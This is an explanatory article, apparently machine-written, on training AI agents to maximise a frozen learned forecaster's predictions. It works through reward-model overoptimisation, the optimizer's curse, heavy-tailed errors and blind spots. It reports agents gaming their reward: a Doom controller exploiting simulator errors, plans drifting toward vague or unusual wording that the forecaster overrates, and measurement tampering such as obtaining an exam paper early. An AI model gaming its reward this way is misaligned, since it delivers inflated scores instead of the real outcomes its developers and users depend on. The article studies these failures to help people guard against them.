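# Training AI agents to maximise a learned forecaster's predictions

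## How a forecast comes to be used as a reward

Training an agent on forecasts is a form of reinforcement learning in which a second model predicts the eventual result of each action, and that prediction is used as the agent's reward. This method suits tasks whose results arrive months or years after the action, too late to use in training.

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives rewards and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, defines the agent as the learner or decision-maker, an action as a decision it makes, and the reward as a number that evaluates the action's immediate consequence. The agent's rule for choosing actions is called its policy. A language model is itself the policy, because it gives a probability to every text it could write, and training changes those probabilities.

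AI systems are already trained on delayed results, but this is harder when the delay is long in calendar time. A chess program learns from a result that comes only at the end of the game, but it can play thousands of games in an afternoon. Suppose instead that an agent writes tutoring plans for school pupils, choosing which topics to cover, in what order and with how much practice, to help them pass an exam a year later. If the reward had to wait for the exam, the developers would get one round of feedback a year, and after a handful of rounds the syllabus and the pupils would have changed.

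Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020), in *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, addressed the same problem at *The Boston Globe*, a newspaper that wanted to choose discounts for its digital subscribers that would maximise revenue over several years. Waiting for that revenue would have meant learning nothing in the meantime, while relying on short-term revenue risked favouring discounts that paid off only briefly. Yang and colleagues therefore predicted the long-term revenue and used the predictions to choose discounts. In their first experiment, with about 45,000 subscribers, the resulting policy did about as well as one learned from the revenue that later came in, with no statistically detectable difference between them.

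That is encouraging, but the newspaper's problem was easier in two ways. First, the prediction drew on six months of each subscriber's reading and payments after the discount, whereas a forecaster of tutoring plans has to predict a plan's results before anyone has followed it. Second, the newspaper had only a few offers to choose from, while an agent that writes free text can choose among a practically unlimited number of plans, including many that no teacher has tried.

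### The training loop

The loop starts with records, which for tutoring would show the plan each past pupil followed and their exam result. Each record amounts to a resolved question, meaning a forecasting question whose answer is now known, in this case whether the pupil would pass on that plan.

Developers then train a forecaster on the records. It takes a pupil's situation and a plan as input and outputs the probability that the pupil will pass. A scoring rule compares that probability with the actual result. A common choice is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, so lower scores are better. If the forecaster gives 0.7, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the pupil passes and 0.7² = 0.49 if the pupil fails.

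Now suppose that 70% of pupils in exactly this situation pass. Stating 0.7 then costs 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. A bolder 0.9 costs 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and a timid 0.5 costs 0.25 as well. In general, for a stated probability p and a true probability q, the expected score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero only when p equals q. The second term is the randomness in the outcome, which no forecaster can remove. A scoring rule is proper if the true probability gets the best expected score, and this guarantee holds as long as the forecast does not affect the outcome.

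Next the developers freeze the forecaster, so its internal settings stop changing and any mistakes it has remain for the whole run. They would have little data to update it with anyway, because the results of the agent's own plans will not exist for a year.

The agent then writes several plans for a given pupil. The forecaster gives each plan a probability of success, which serves as its reward. A training algorithm makes the agent more likely to write the plans that scored above the group's average and less likely to write the others. This repeats for the next pupil, thousands of times over. No pupil follows any of these plans during training, so the plans are never tested against real exam results.

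### What the agent maximises

Write V(a) for the result that action a would produce on average: here, the share of such pupils who would pass if they followed plan a. Write f(a) for the forecast. The forecast error is e(a) = f(a) − V(a), which rearranges to

f(a) = V(a) + e(a).

An agent that maximises f maximises the sum of V and e, and nothing in the reward separates the two. The agent gets the same reward for a percentage point of overestimate as for a percentage point gained through better teaching.

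An agent may have to choose between two plans. Under plan A, 70% of pupils would pass, and the forecaster predicts 68%. Under plan B, 66% would pass, but the forecaster predicts 75%. Training moves the agent to plan B, which raises its reward by 7 points and lowers the real pass rate by 4. Errors that differ between plans can do this damage because they can reverse the plans' ranking. If the forecaster had overestimated both plans by 9 points, it would still have ranked them correctly and the agent would have lost nothing. A forecaster that overestimates every plan equally is therefore harmless as a reward, though it would mislead a head teacher planning next year's classes.

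A good Brier score offers only limited protection here because it averages the squared error over the plans in the records. The agent moves beyond those plans, towards wherever f is highest.

The forecaster in this loop is a reward model, which is a learned model that supplies rewards. Its output is called the proxy reward, and training optimises this score. Developers check the result against a better measure, called the gold reward, which for tutoring would be the real exam results. Overoptimisation is the stage of training when the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls.

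To limit this, developers usually penalise the agent for moving away from the policy it started with. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares how probable a text is under the trained policy and under the starting one. It is the average logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, taken over texts that the trained policy writes. If the starting model wrote some kind of plan one time in a hundred, and the trained model writes only that kind but is otherwise unchanged, the KL divergence is ln 100, or about 4.6.

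### The loop in use

The clearest demonstration that the loop can work comes from advertising, where results are quick. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a reward model at Meta on past advertisements to score a text by how well it draws clicks. They then trained a language model, AdLlama, to maximise

predicted performance − β × (KL divergence) − α × (length of the text),

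where β and α set the size of the two penalties. They added the length penalty because the model tended to write ads that were too long, which may be a small case of an agent finding something its reward model overrates. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, those who had AdLlama got a click-through rate 6.7% higher than those who had a model trained to imitate selected ads. So a gain on the proxy did carry over to real clicks. But the check took ten weeks, which an exam a year away does not allow, and clicks were themselves a stand-in for purchases, which happen too rarely to give a clear signal.

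When an outcome takes a long time to arrive, the forecaster's predictions tend not to be checked against it. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) set out to train a model to propose research ideas that other scientists would take up. They first trained a forecaster on about 35,000 computer science papers to sort ideas into five bands of citations per year. It picked the right band 48% of the time, against 27.7% for GPT-5 without special training. The agent then wrote four ideas for each research goal and received a reward between 0 and 5 for each idea, based on its predicted band. One pass through the 35,000 training goals requires scoring about 140,000 ideas, too many for anyone to write the papers and wait for their citations.

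Nobody knows how often other scientists would cite the ideas. Kale and colleagues used three language models to judge them against published ideas for the same goals. By majority vote, the share of ideas rated as impactful rose from 30.7% before training to 51.7% after. All three judges rated the trained model higher, which is some evidence of improvement, but their ratings differed widely. GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% of the trained model's ideas as impactful, and GPT-5.1 only 19.9%. One sample idea describes a new system for detecting faked faces and claims state-of-the-art results on two benchmarks, although the system was only a proposal. The training descriptions were supposed to leave such results out. A single sample cannot show that the forecaster rewarded the claim, but such a sentence might easily raise the forecast without changing V. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a similar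 arrangement, in which a judge trained on citations supplies the reward for a model that proposes ideas.

There is also a real example in tutoring, though its forecast covers much less than a year. In *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) used a model that predicts whether a pupil will answer the tutor's next question correctly. They combined this prediction with a grade for good teaching practice to score ready-made tutor replies, then trained a tutor to prefer the better reply in each pair. The average predicted chance of a correct answer was 0.65 for the trained tutor's replies, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o's and 0.45 for human tutors'.

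No real pupils took part, and the same predictor supplied both the training signal and the measurement. Most of the tutor's gain came from setting smaller tasks. In one dialogue, GPT-4o asked the pupil to recalculate a total profit, while the trained tutor asked for 50 divided by 2. That may be sensible teaching for a pupil who is stuck, or it may just be an easier question. Two human volunteers also ranked the trained tutor's replies as the most likely to get a correct answer, but their individual rankings hardly agreed with each other. It is unknown what pupils would know a year later.

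### How good the forecasters are

Everything so far depends on e, so it matters how accurate forecasters have become. Many of the best evidence-based forecasters are language models that developers trained on resolved questions, often by reinforcement learning. The forecaster's reward in that training is easy to confuse with the agent's reward, but it is a score computed from the actual answer, whereas the agent's reward is the forecaster's output. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) makes the same distinction when it contrasts strictly proper scoring rules with learned proxies, whose optimisation need not preserve the behaviour that developers care about.

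Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a fairly small model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket and 100,000 machine-generated ones, with the negative Brier score as the reward. On 1,265 later questions, the score improved from 0.215 to 0.190 when they pooled seven forecasts per question. Market prices still scored much better, at 0.151. They also found that a proper scoring rule is not enough by itself, because one standard training algorithm rescales the rewards within each question, which shrinks the penalty for a rare large error. Without further safeguards, that algorithm drove 39% of forecasts below 10% or above 90%.

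A year later the gains were larger. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave a model only news from before a cutoff date, asked it about events after that date, and had a separate model look up what happened. They used another proper scoring rule, the log score, which rewards the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. After training on 5,120 questions, the model's Brier score on 293 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus fell from 0.247 to 0.179, an improvement of 27%. Before training, it had done barely better than answering 50% to every question, which scores 0.25. The trained model also beat an untrained one seven times its size, and its calibration error halved. Calibration is a property of many forecasts together. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) explains that about 30% of the events that a perfectly calibrated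 forecaster puts at 0.7 should fail to happen.

By late 2026 the best AI forecasters predicted about as well as the best people. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times) reports that an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time on 5 September, and that other AIs came second and fifth. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a separate Metaculus comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance (p = 0.935), though four of the professionals individually beat every bot. The gap between the teams had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

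These are strong results, and a developer could reasonably want to use such a forecaster as a reward. But the tests limit what the results show. Their horizons are short, at four months for the Cup and days to several weeks for the questions in *Future-as-Label*. The blog Astral Codex Ten points out that researchers favour short-term questions because they do not want to wait decades for results. The same post reports that, about a year earlier, AI forecasters did worse on conditional questions, and "would this pupil pass on this plan?" is a conditional question.

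The other limit, which matters more for training, is that no agent was trying to push the forecasts up. The Cup's questions were about things like the price of Brent crude, and no process had searched through thousands of possible questions for the ones on which the bots' forecasts would be too high. *Future-as-Label* describes its outcomes as independent of the model, which makes them good test material. A forecaster that is badly wrong on one question in fifty can still win tournaments, but it could do poorly as a reward if the agent can learn to produce mostly cases of that one kind. In *Recursive forecasting*, a post that proposes building long forecasts out of chains of short ones, Arun expects the answers to become much less reliable once developers train a policy against them.

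### Four sources of trouble

Several different things can go wrong between a high forecast and a good result, and they call for different remedies.

Chance error comes from having data on a limited number of pupils. It makes the forecasts a little too high for some plans and a little too low for others, in no particular pattern. These errors would roughly cancel across all plans, but they do not cancel across the plans that an agent picks for their high forecasts.

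A forecaster's error is systematic when it is consistently wrong about a kind of action or situation, which is called a blind spot. Suppose the pupils in the records who did a few past exam papers tended to pass, but no pupil did only past papers all year. The forecaster may then give a very high forecast to a plan that consists of past papers from September to June. More records of the same ordinary plans would not remove this blind spot.

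A forecast can also be performative, meaning that it alters the outcome it predicts. If the school shows the forecasts to teachers, and teachers spend less time on pupils with poor prospects, a low forecast makes a pupil more likely to fail. V(a) then depends partly on f(a), so it is no longer a fixed target.

The last problem remains even when e(a) is zero for every plan. The school records exam passes, but it wants pupils to understand mathematics. A plan could raise the pass rate by drilling pupils on the examiner's favourite questions or by obtaining the paper in advance. Measurement tampering means raising the recorded outcome without bringing about what the record was meant to show. Better forecasting would not prevent this, because a perfect forecaster would correctly predict the inflated pass rate and the plan would receive the full reward.

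## Why the agent favours actions that are hard to forecast

If an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average turn out worse than estimated, even when the errors average zero for every option. This happens because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate when its error is positive. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and measured it in simple cases. When every option is worth exactly zero and the estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85 with three options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

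Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof that does not depend on the shape of the errors. Take the option with the highest forecast (the chosen one) and the option with the highest true value (the best one). The chosen option has a forecast at least as high as the best option's, and a true value no higher. So

f(chosen) − V(chosen) ≥ f(best) − V(best).

The right-hand side averages zero because the best option doesn't depend on the forecasts. The left-hand side, the forecast error on the chosen option, therefore averages zero or more.

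The effect weakens when the options' true values differ. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the average overestimate falls to 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this figure from the original article's 0.22 after learning of an error in their simulation. The effect also weakens when the options share errors. If every option has the same error, the ranking is correct, as with the forecaster that overestimates every tutoring plan by 9 points.

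### How much of a high forecast is real

Suppose the true values V of the available plans follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance σv². The forecast errors e are also normal with mean zero, have variance σe², and are independent of V. The forecast is f = V + e. Among plans that receive a particular forecast f, the share with true value V is proportional to

exp(−V² / 2σv²) × exp(−(f − V)² / 2σe²).

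The first factor reflects how common plans of that value are, and the second how common an error of f − V is. Their product is another normal curve in V, so its mean lies at its peak. Setting the derivative of the exponent to zero gives V/σv² = (f − V)/σe², and solving for V gives

E[V | f] = f · σv² / (σv² + σe²).

The fraction on the right is the shrinkage factor. If the errors vary as much as the true values do, the factor is one half, and a plan with a forecast of 3 is worth 1.5 on average.

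*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested a version of this formula on language models that rewrote their own instructions. Each rewrite was scored on a small set of questions and on a held-out part of a 600-question set. With 16 questions in the small set, the winning rewrite's real advantage over the others in its round was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. Multiplying the measured advantages by an estimated shrinkage factor brought their average within 0.6 percentage points of the held-out average, compared with 5 points before. The normal model gave estimates that were too high where a few disastrously bad rewrites stretched the distribution beyond a normal curve.

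### Two pools of plans

The size of the error can also differ between plans. Suppose a tutoring agent can choose from two pools of 100 plans each. Pool A contains familiar plans, much like those in the school's records, and pool B contains unusual ones. The pools are equally good, with true values that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both. The forecast errors also average 0 in both, but their standard deviation is 0.5 in pool A and 2 in pool B.

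The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.508. Multiplying that by the standard deviation of the forecasts gives the expected highest forecast in each pool, and multiplying the result by the shrinkage factor gives the expected true value of that action.

| | Pool A (familiar) | Pool B (unusual) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of forecasts | √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.118 | √(1 + 4) ≈ 2.236 |
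| Expected best forecast | 2.80 | 5.61 |
| Shrinkage factor | 1/1.25 = 0.8 | 1/5 = 0.2 |
| Average true value behind it | 2.24 | 1.12 |

An agent that chooses the plan with the highest forecast out of all 200 picks an unusual one more than 99% of the time. Its reward averages about 5.6, but the plan is actually worth about 1.1, half of what the familiar plan with the highest forecast would have delivered.

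Larger forecast errors raise the best forecast and lower the true value behind it. If m is the average highest draw (2.508 here), the expected best forecast is m√(σv² + σe²) and the expected true value behind it is mσv²/√(σv² + σe²). The unusual plans don't have to be common to have this effect. With only six of them, the best forecast averages 2.83, slightly above the best from 100 familiar plans, while the true value behind it averages 0.57. Searching more plans doesn't close the gap in true value either. With 1,000 plans in each pool, the unusual plan with the highest forecast has an expected forecast of 7.25 and an expected true value of 1.45, still half of the 2.90 expected from the familiar plan with the highest forecast.

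The unusual plan is still better than an average plan, which is worth 0. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls this kind of loss regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Optimisation raises true value and noise in proportion to their variances. If independent normal noise were the only problem, the gold reward would always rise along with the proxy, but more slowly. The paper reports gold rewards that rose and then fell, so such noise cannot be the whole explanation.

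Training still favours unusual plans when it shifts probabilities gradually instead of picking one plan from a list. With a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies each plan's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(f/β). This factor grows exponentially with f, so a plan gains more weight from an overestimate of 2 than it loses from an underestimate of 2. Suppose there are very many familiar and unusual plans, the agent starts by writing both kinds equally often, and β is 1. The ideal policy then writes unusual plans 87% of the time, and its average plan is worth 1. If the agent had moved the same KL distance towards only the best-looking familiar plans, its average plan would have been worth about 1.7.

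### Shrinking each forecast by its own uncertainty

If the forecaster reported E[V | f] instead of its raw estimate f, it would multiply f by 0.8 for familiar plans and by 0.2 for unusual ones. The best forecast would then average 2.24 among familiar plans and 1.12 among unusual ones, and the agent would almost always choose a familiar plan.

Smith and Winkler recommended this remedy, and the blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) proves that it improves the choices as well as the estimates. For any set of raw estimates, a plan's shrunk forecast is its average true value given those estimates. The agent's choice depends only on the estimates, so the chosen plan's true value equals its shrunk forecast on average. By the same reasoning, no other rule for choosing from those estimates does better on average than picking the plan with the highest shrunk forecast.

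If the forecaster is equally unsure about every plan, shrinking its forecasts multiplies them all by the same number, so their ranking does not change. The developers would get a more realistic prediction of the result, but the agent would choose the same plan. Something similar happened in Hu and Tang's experiments. Their Bayesian rule shrank the estimates for all the rewrites in a round by the same factor, so it could change whether the winner was accepted but not which rewrite won. Over whole runs, it did no better than keeping whatever scored higher.

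So the benefit comes from knowing which forecasts are less reliable. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply the distributions. In the example, the factors 0.8 and 0.2 came from known values of σv and σe, but a real forecaster has to learn those values from records.

### Calibration on the records is not enough

A forecaster may have the right amount of caution overall and the wrong amount for the plans that matter. Suppose 95% of the school's records concern familiar plans and 5% unusual ones, and the forecaster uses one shrinkage factor for both. The factor that fits the records best is

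1 / (1 + 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 4) ≈ 0.70.

Across all the records, the true value rises by an average of one point for each one-point rise in the forecast, so on average the forecasts are neither too extreme nor too cautious. But they are too cautious for familiar plans and not nearly cautious enough for unusual ones. The best familiar plan now gets a forecast of about 1.95 and the best unusual plan about 3.90, so the agent still chooses the unusual one.

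Some calibration results seem to offer stronger guarantees, but they concern cases that keep arriving from the same source. According to *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025), decision makers can act on a calibrated predictor as though it were the best possible one. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) finds that under a weaker condition, decision calibration, taking forecasts at face value is still the best rule in the worst case. Unlike a doctor who uses calibrated forecasts to decide which arriving patients to treat, the agent chooses which plans the forecaster sees, and as training goes on it writes fewer and fewer plans of the kind on which the developers checked the calibration. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (2021) also shows that the data needed to learn decision calibration depends on how many actions the decision maker has, and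 an agent that writes free text has a practically unlimited number.

In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) show how large the gap can be. They simulated the placement of refugees in 43 American locations, where the chance of finding a job depended on the person and on the location but not on the match between them. With every location full, no assignment could raise expected employment. They trained models on randomly assigned past placements, used the models to find the best assignment, and then evaluated it with model predictions. Although the models were accurate, stable and calibrated on the historical data, the evaluation showed gains of around 60% when the true gain was zero.

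Published studies of real refugee matching had reported gains of 22% to 75% using similar methods. The simulation doesn't show that those gains were false, and one of the research groups has since developed estimates that avoid the problem. But evaluating optimised decisions with a predictive model is common. Of the 55 papers that Bastani and colleagues found in the journal *Management Science*, 53 did so.

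### When a proper scoring rule produces the right caution

A good objection is that the optimizer's curse is a problem for crude estimates, and that good training removes it. The equation f = V + e, with e independent of V, describes something like a noisy thermometer. A forecaster trained on outcomes with a proper scoring rule is different, because the rule penalises overconfidence. In the two-pool example, training on squared error would reward the forecaster for learning the factors 0.8 and 0.2 by itself. Its forecasts for unusual plans would then stay close to the average, and an agent that maximised them would mostly choose familiar plans.

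The reply is right when the records contain plenty of plans like the ones the agent will write, and when the forecaster can recognise from a plan's text how little evidence it has. It fails when such plans are missing from the records, because the scoring rule never penalises overconfidence about them. It is also weak when they are rare. If the forecaster fails to shrink its estimates for unusual plans, its average squared error on them is 4 instead of 0.8. But if only one record in 1,000 concerns an unusual plan, this raises the average over all records by just 0.0032, compared with an unavoidable error of about 0.2. A developer would hardly notice the difference, even though the agent's reward depends on exactly those forecasts. Training can also undermine the forecaster's caution directly, as happened when the algorithm drove many of Turtel and colleagues' forecasts to extremes.

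When a forecaster hedges between two explanations, its predictions can be wrong in ways that an optimiser exploits. Bastani and colleagues give an example with two cities, one of which received nearly all past refugees. A personal trait affects employment equally in both, but there are too few records from the other city to tell whether the trait matters everywhere or only in the common city. Their model uses ridge regression, which keeps estimated effects small and here splits the effect evenly between the two explanations. Predictions for the rarely used city therefore fall halfway between a person's real prospects and the average, which is too high for anyone with below-average prospects. The optimiser sends all these people to the rarely used city, and their predicted employment rises although the move does nothing for them.

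The same could happen with tutoring plans. Suppose a pupil has a 30% chance of passing whichever plan the agent writes, at a school where 60% pass. If the forecaster is unsure about an unusual plan and hedges halfway towards the school average, it predicts a 45% chance. The agent then gains 15 percentage points of predicted success by writing an unusual plan. For a pupil with a 90% chance, the same hedging gives 75% and steers the agent towards familiar plans. Hedging therefore guards against overestimates for the stronger pupil but causes one for the weaker pupil, who probably needs a good plan more. The forecaster would have to hedge towards each pupil's own chance of passing to avoid this.

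### Heavy-tailed errors

When errors are normally distributed, very large overestimates are so rare that selection still brings some true improvement. It may not if errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x increases. Formally, e^(tx) × P(error > x) grows without limit for every t > 0.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed rewards can make a KL penalty ineffective. If the starting policy's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target average reward and any KL divergence above zero, there is a policy that beats the target and stays within that divergence. This holds even if the error depends on the true value. If the errors are heavy-tailed but the true value is light-tailed, the average true value of such policies approaches a level no higher than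 the starting policy's as the divergence goes to zero.

Suppose the chance of an error above x is 1/x³, and the agent behaves as before except that 1% of its plans have errors above 1,000. The average forecast rises by about 15. The KL divergence is only about 0.15, because such plans were originally one in a billion and the KL formula takes the logarithm of that rarity. If instead one in 100,000 of the agent's plans has an error above a million, the average forecast again rises by about 15 and the divergence falls to 0.0003. If the errors were normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the first policy would have a divergence of about 5,000.

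Kwa and colleagues also considered selecting every plan whose forecast exceeds a threshold. Here they do assume that error and true value are independent. They also assume that the true value has a finite mean, that the error is subexponential (a slightly stronger condition than heavy-tailed), and that the true value's tail is lighter by more than a factor of t:

t^p × P(V > t) / P(e > t) → 0 for some p > 1.

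As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected plans then falls back to the average of all plans. Nearly every extreme forecast comes from an extreme error, so a forecast's height no longer gives information about V. If the errors are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's average true value instead grows without limit as the developer relaxes the KL penalty.

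How much this matters depends on what the forecaster predicts. A probability of passing an exam cannot exceed 1, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case. Revenue forecasts have no such ceiling, and capping them removes the agent's incentive to care about very large gains and losses. The theorem shows only that bad policies exist near the starting policy, and training may not find them. In tests of two open reward models, the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. For one model, the most extreme text a search found was so improbable that a policy writing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the starting policy and raise the average reward by about 0.02.

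Light-tailed errors are not enough if the size of the error depends on the quality of the plan. In a counterexample from the same paper, true values are normal with standard deviation 1. The forecaster is exactly right about very good and very bad plans, but for plans within one standard deviation of average, its errors are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The highest forecasts go almost entirely to these mediocre plans, because large errors in their favour are more common than equally high true values. Plans with forecasts above 1.1 are worth about 0.74 on average, while those with forecasts above 3.5 are worth only about 0.31. As the threshold rises further, the average eventually approaches 1, not 0 as the paper states, because extreme selection slowly favours the better end of the mediocre band, but the gain is still capped. A gold reward can therefore fall for a while even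 when the forecaster is unbiased at every level of quality.

### Vagueness and novelty without any intent to confuse

An agent can come to favour actions that are hard to forecast without trying to mislead the forecaster, or even representing it. For example, if a plan says "give extra practice where the pupil needs it", the forecaster has to infer what a teacher would actually do, and small changes of wording may make its prediction too high or too low. Forecasts for vague plans would then have larger errors than forecasts for plans that list the exercises.

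Suppose the agent writes eight plans for a pupil, four clear ones with the errors of pool A and four vague ones with the errors of pool B. A vague plan gets the highest forecast about 74% of the time. If the developers train the agent to imitate the top plan in each group, the share of vague plans could rise from a half to almost three quarters in one round. The method that compares each plan with the group's average favours vague plans less directly. A vague plan also gets the lowest forecast 74% of the time, so the rewards and penalties for vagueness in general cancel out at first. But the method still reinforces the particular vague wording that the forecaster overrates. Because the forecaster is frozen, it keeps overrating the same wording, and the agent writes it more and more.

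Novel outputs can become more common in the same way. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, had a language model write up to 512 answers to each school maths problem and kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. As the number of answers grew, the selected answers became less typical. Accuracy peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% with 512 answers. When they ignored the reward model and picked the answer that looked most typical, accuracy with 512 answers was 80.3%. Selecting unusual answers was evidently a large part of the problem, although some of the loss may come from the reward model consistently giving certain formats higher scores, rather than from chance errors in its scores.

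This drift is easy to confuse with the behaviour of agents that are rewarded for prediction error itself. Researchers use such rewards to encourage exploration, on the reasoning that whatever the predictor gets wrong is worth exploring. The known drawback, described in *Exploration and Exploitation in Visuomotor Prediction of Autonomous Agents* (Bliek, 2013), is that the agent may seek out noise or even move so erratically that the predictor cannot learn. In Bliek's test, which used a simulated camera moving over a picture, rewarding error led to wide exploration without this problem, because every part of the picture could be learned. An alternative is to reward the fall in prediction error over time, so that the agent gains nothing from watching noise.

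An agent that maximises forecasts gains only from overestimates, whereas the exploring agent would earn just as much from an underestimate, which is equally surprising. The forecast-maximising agent also gains nothing from randomness alone. If a plan's result depends on a fair coin toss and the forecaster gives it a 50% chance of success, the outcome will be surprising every time, but the forecast error e is zero. The agent is drawn to uncertainty about how good a plan is on average, because only then can the forecast be too high.

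## Blind spots left by the forecaster's training data

A blind spot is more useful to the agent than a chance error. Once the agent has learned in training to produce a kind of plan that the forecaster overrates, it can write that kind of plan for every pupil and get the same overestimate each time.

### Actions missing from the records

Suppose the school's former pupils each did between zero and ten past exam papers a year. The pass rate was 50% for those who did none, 60% for those who did five and 70% for those who did ten. A forecaster could fit this as two percentage points per paper and so predict a 90% pass rate for a plan with 20 papers a year. But 20 papers might leave so little time for teaching that only 45% would pass.

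Another forecaster, whose curve turned downwards after ten papers, would fit the records equally well. The Brier score can't distinguish between the two because no pupil did more than ten papers. Ten times as many records of the same kind would make the estimate of the slope more precise, and might reduce the uncertainty in the first forecaster's 90% prediction.

A plan with 11 papers gets a slightly higher forecast than one with ten, and a plan with 12 gets a higher one still. Ordinary training therefore leads the agent beyond the range of the records one paper at a time, so it doesn't have to find the 20-paper plan by luck.

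The best-known case comes from the video game Doom. In 2018, as *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts, Ha and Schmidhuber built a learned simulator of the game, also known as a world model. One neural network compressed each frame into a short code, and a second predicted how that code would change. They then trained a very small network, the controller, entirely inside the simulator to move the player.

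The controller got a high score partly by exploiting errors in the simulator. In some runs, it moved in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing any fireballs. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller moved in a way that made it disappear, which doesn't happen in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that such a policy fails in the real game, usually because it visits states far from the training data, where the simulator is wrong.

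A world model is a forecaster that works one step at a time. If developers run it forward under some policy and add up the predicted rewards, the total is a forecast f for that policy, while V is the total the policy would earn in the real game. The controller had the advantage of being able to read the simulator's internal memory, whereas a tutoring agent receives only a number for each plan. But the agent receives many thousands of these numbers, which is enough to steer its plans towards 20 past papers.

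### Robots trained in a learned video model

Learned simulators have improved a great deal since 2018, and training agents on them has become common. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?*, an August 2026 survey, covers models that supply agents with rewards, critiques and simulated trial runs. It warns that using a confidently wrong model can be worse than using no model.

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, measured both the benefit and the problem of training robot-arm policies inside a video model. The model takes recent camera frames and the robot's next movements and generates the frames that should follow. A small classifier then judges from these frames whether the robot has completed its task, and its verdict is the reward. The problem is that the video may show a successful grasp when the actual gripper would have missed.

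Most of the tests used LIBERO, a benchmark of robot tasks that runs in a conventional physics simulator. Results in this simulator counted as the true outcomes. For each group of ten tasks, the team limited itself to 2,500 simulator runs. It trained the video model on 1,500 runs by the starting policy, trained the policy inside the video model, and then updated the video model with 1,000 runs by the improved policy. Before the update, the success rate inside the video model could keep rising while the true success rate lagged behind. The two rates agreed more closely after the update.

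The team also varied the data behind the video model, and this comparison bears directly on blind spots.

| Runs used to train the video model | True success after policy training |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy, no further training) | 50.0% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 by the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 by the starting policy and 1,000 by the improved policy | 82.5% |

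Adding a thousand runs by the improved policy produced a gain of 6.7 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for a thousand more runs by the starting policy. The comparison covers only two of the four task groups, so the exact figures are tentative, but a larger gain from the improved policy's runs is what one would expect if the forecaster's remaining errors were in situations the starting policy rarely reached.

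Training in an imperfect simulator still improved the policy substantially. Starting from a policy trained on very few demonstrations, the full method raised true success across all four task groups from 40.5% to 69.5%. Reinforcement learning directly on the same 2,500 true runs reached only 44.6%. In 90 trials on each of two physical robot arms, success also rose, from 51.1% to 80.0% on one arm and from 15.5% to 28.9% on a less precise one. WMPO, an earlier method that trains the policy in a video model without this kind of update, averaged 50.9% on LIBERO and gained nothing on the group with the longest tasks. But it used a different video model, so the missing update may not fully explain its lower results.

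For the tutoring agent, the useful thousand runs are the slow ones. It takes minutes to see whether a robot has picked up a banana, but a year to see whether a tutoring plan has worked.

Errors also build up the further ahead the video model predicts. Its footage differed from the true footage about twice as much over 512 frames as over 128 (0.091 against 0.047 on a standard measure of visual difference). Jiang, Zhou and colleagues therefore started some simulated runs near the point where the robot tended to fail, so that the model had less to predict. Without this step, the true success rate on the two task groups fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

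### Reversed rankings

One might hope that a sufficiently accurate simulator would leave the agent nothing to exploit. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that, in a strict sense, this hope fails. Write J(π) for the total reward that policy π earns on average in the real environment, and J′(π) for the total it earns in the learned one. The learned model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

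J(π) > J(π′) but J′(π′) > J′(π).

The policy with the higher forecast would actually lead to a worse outcome. In the earlier tutoring example, more pupils would pass under plan A, but plan B has the higher forecast.

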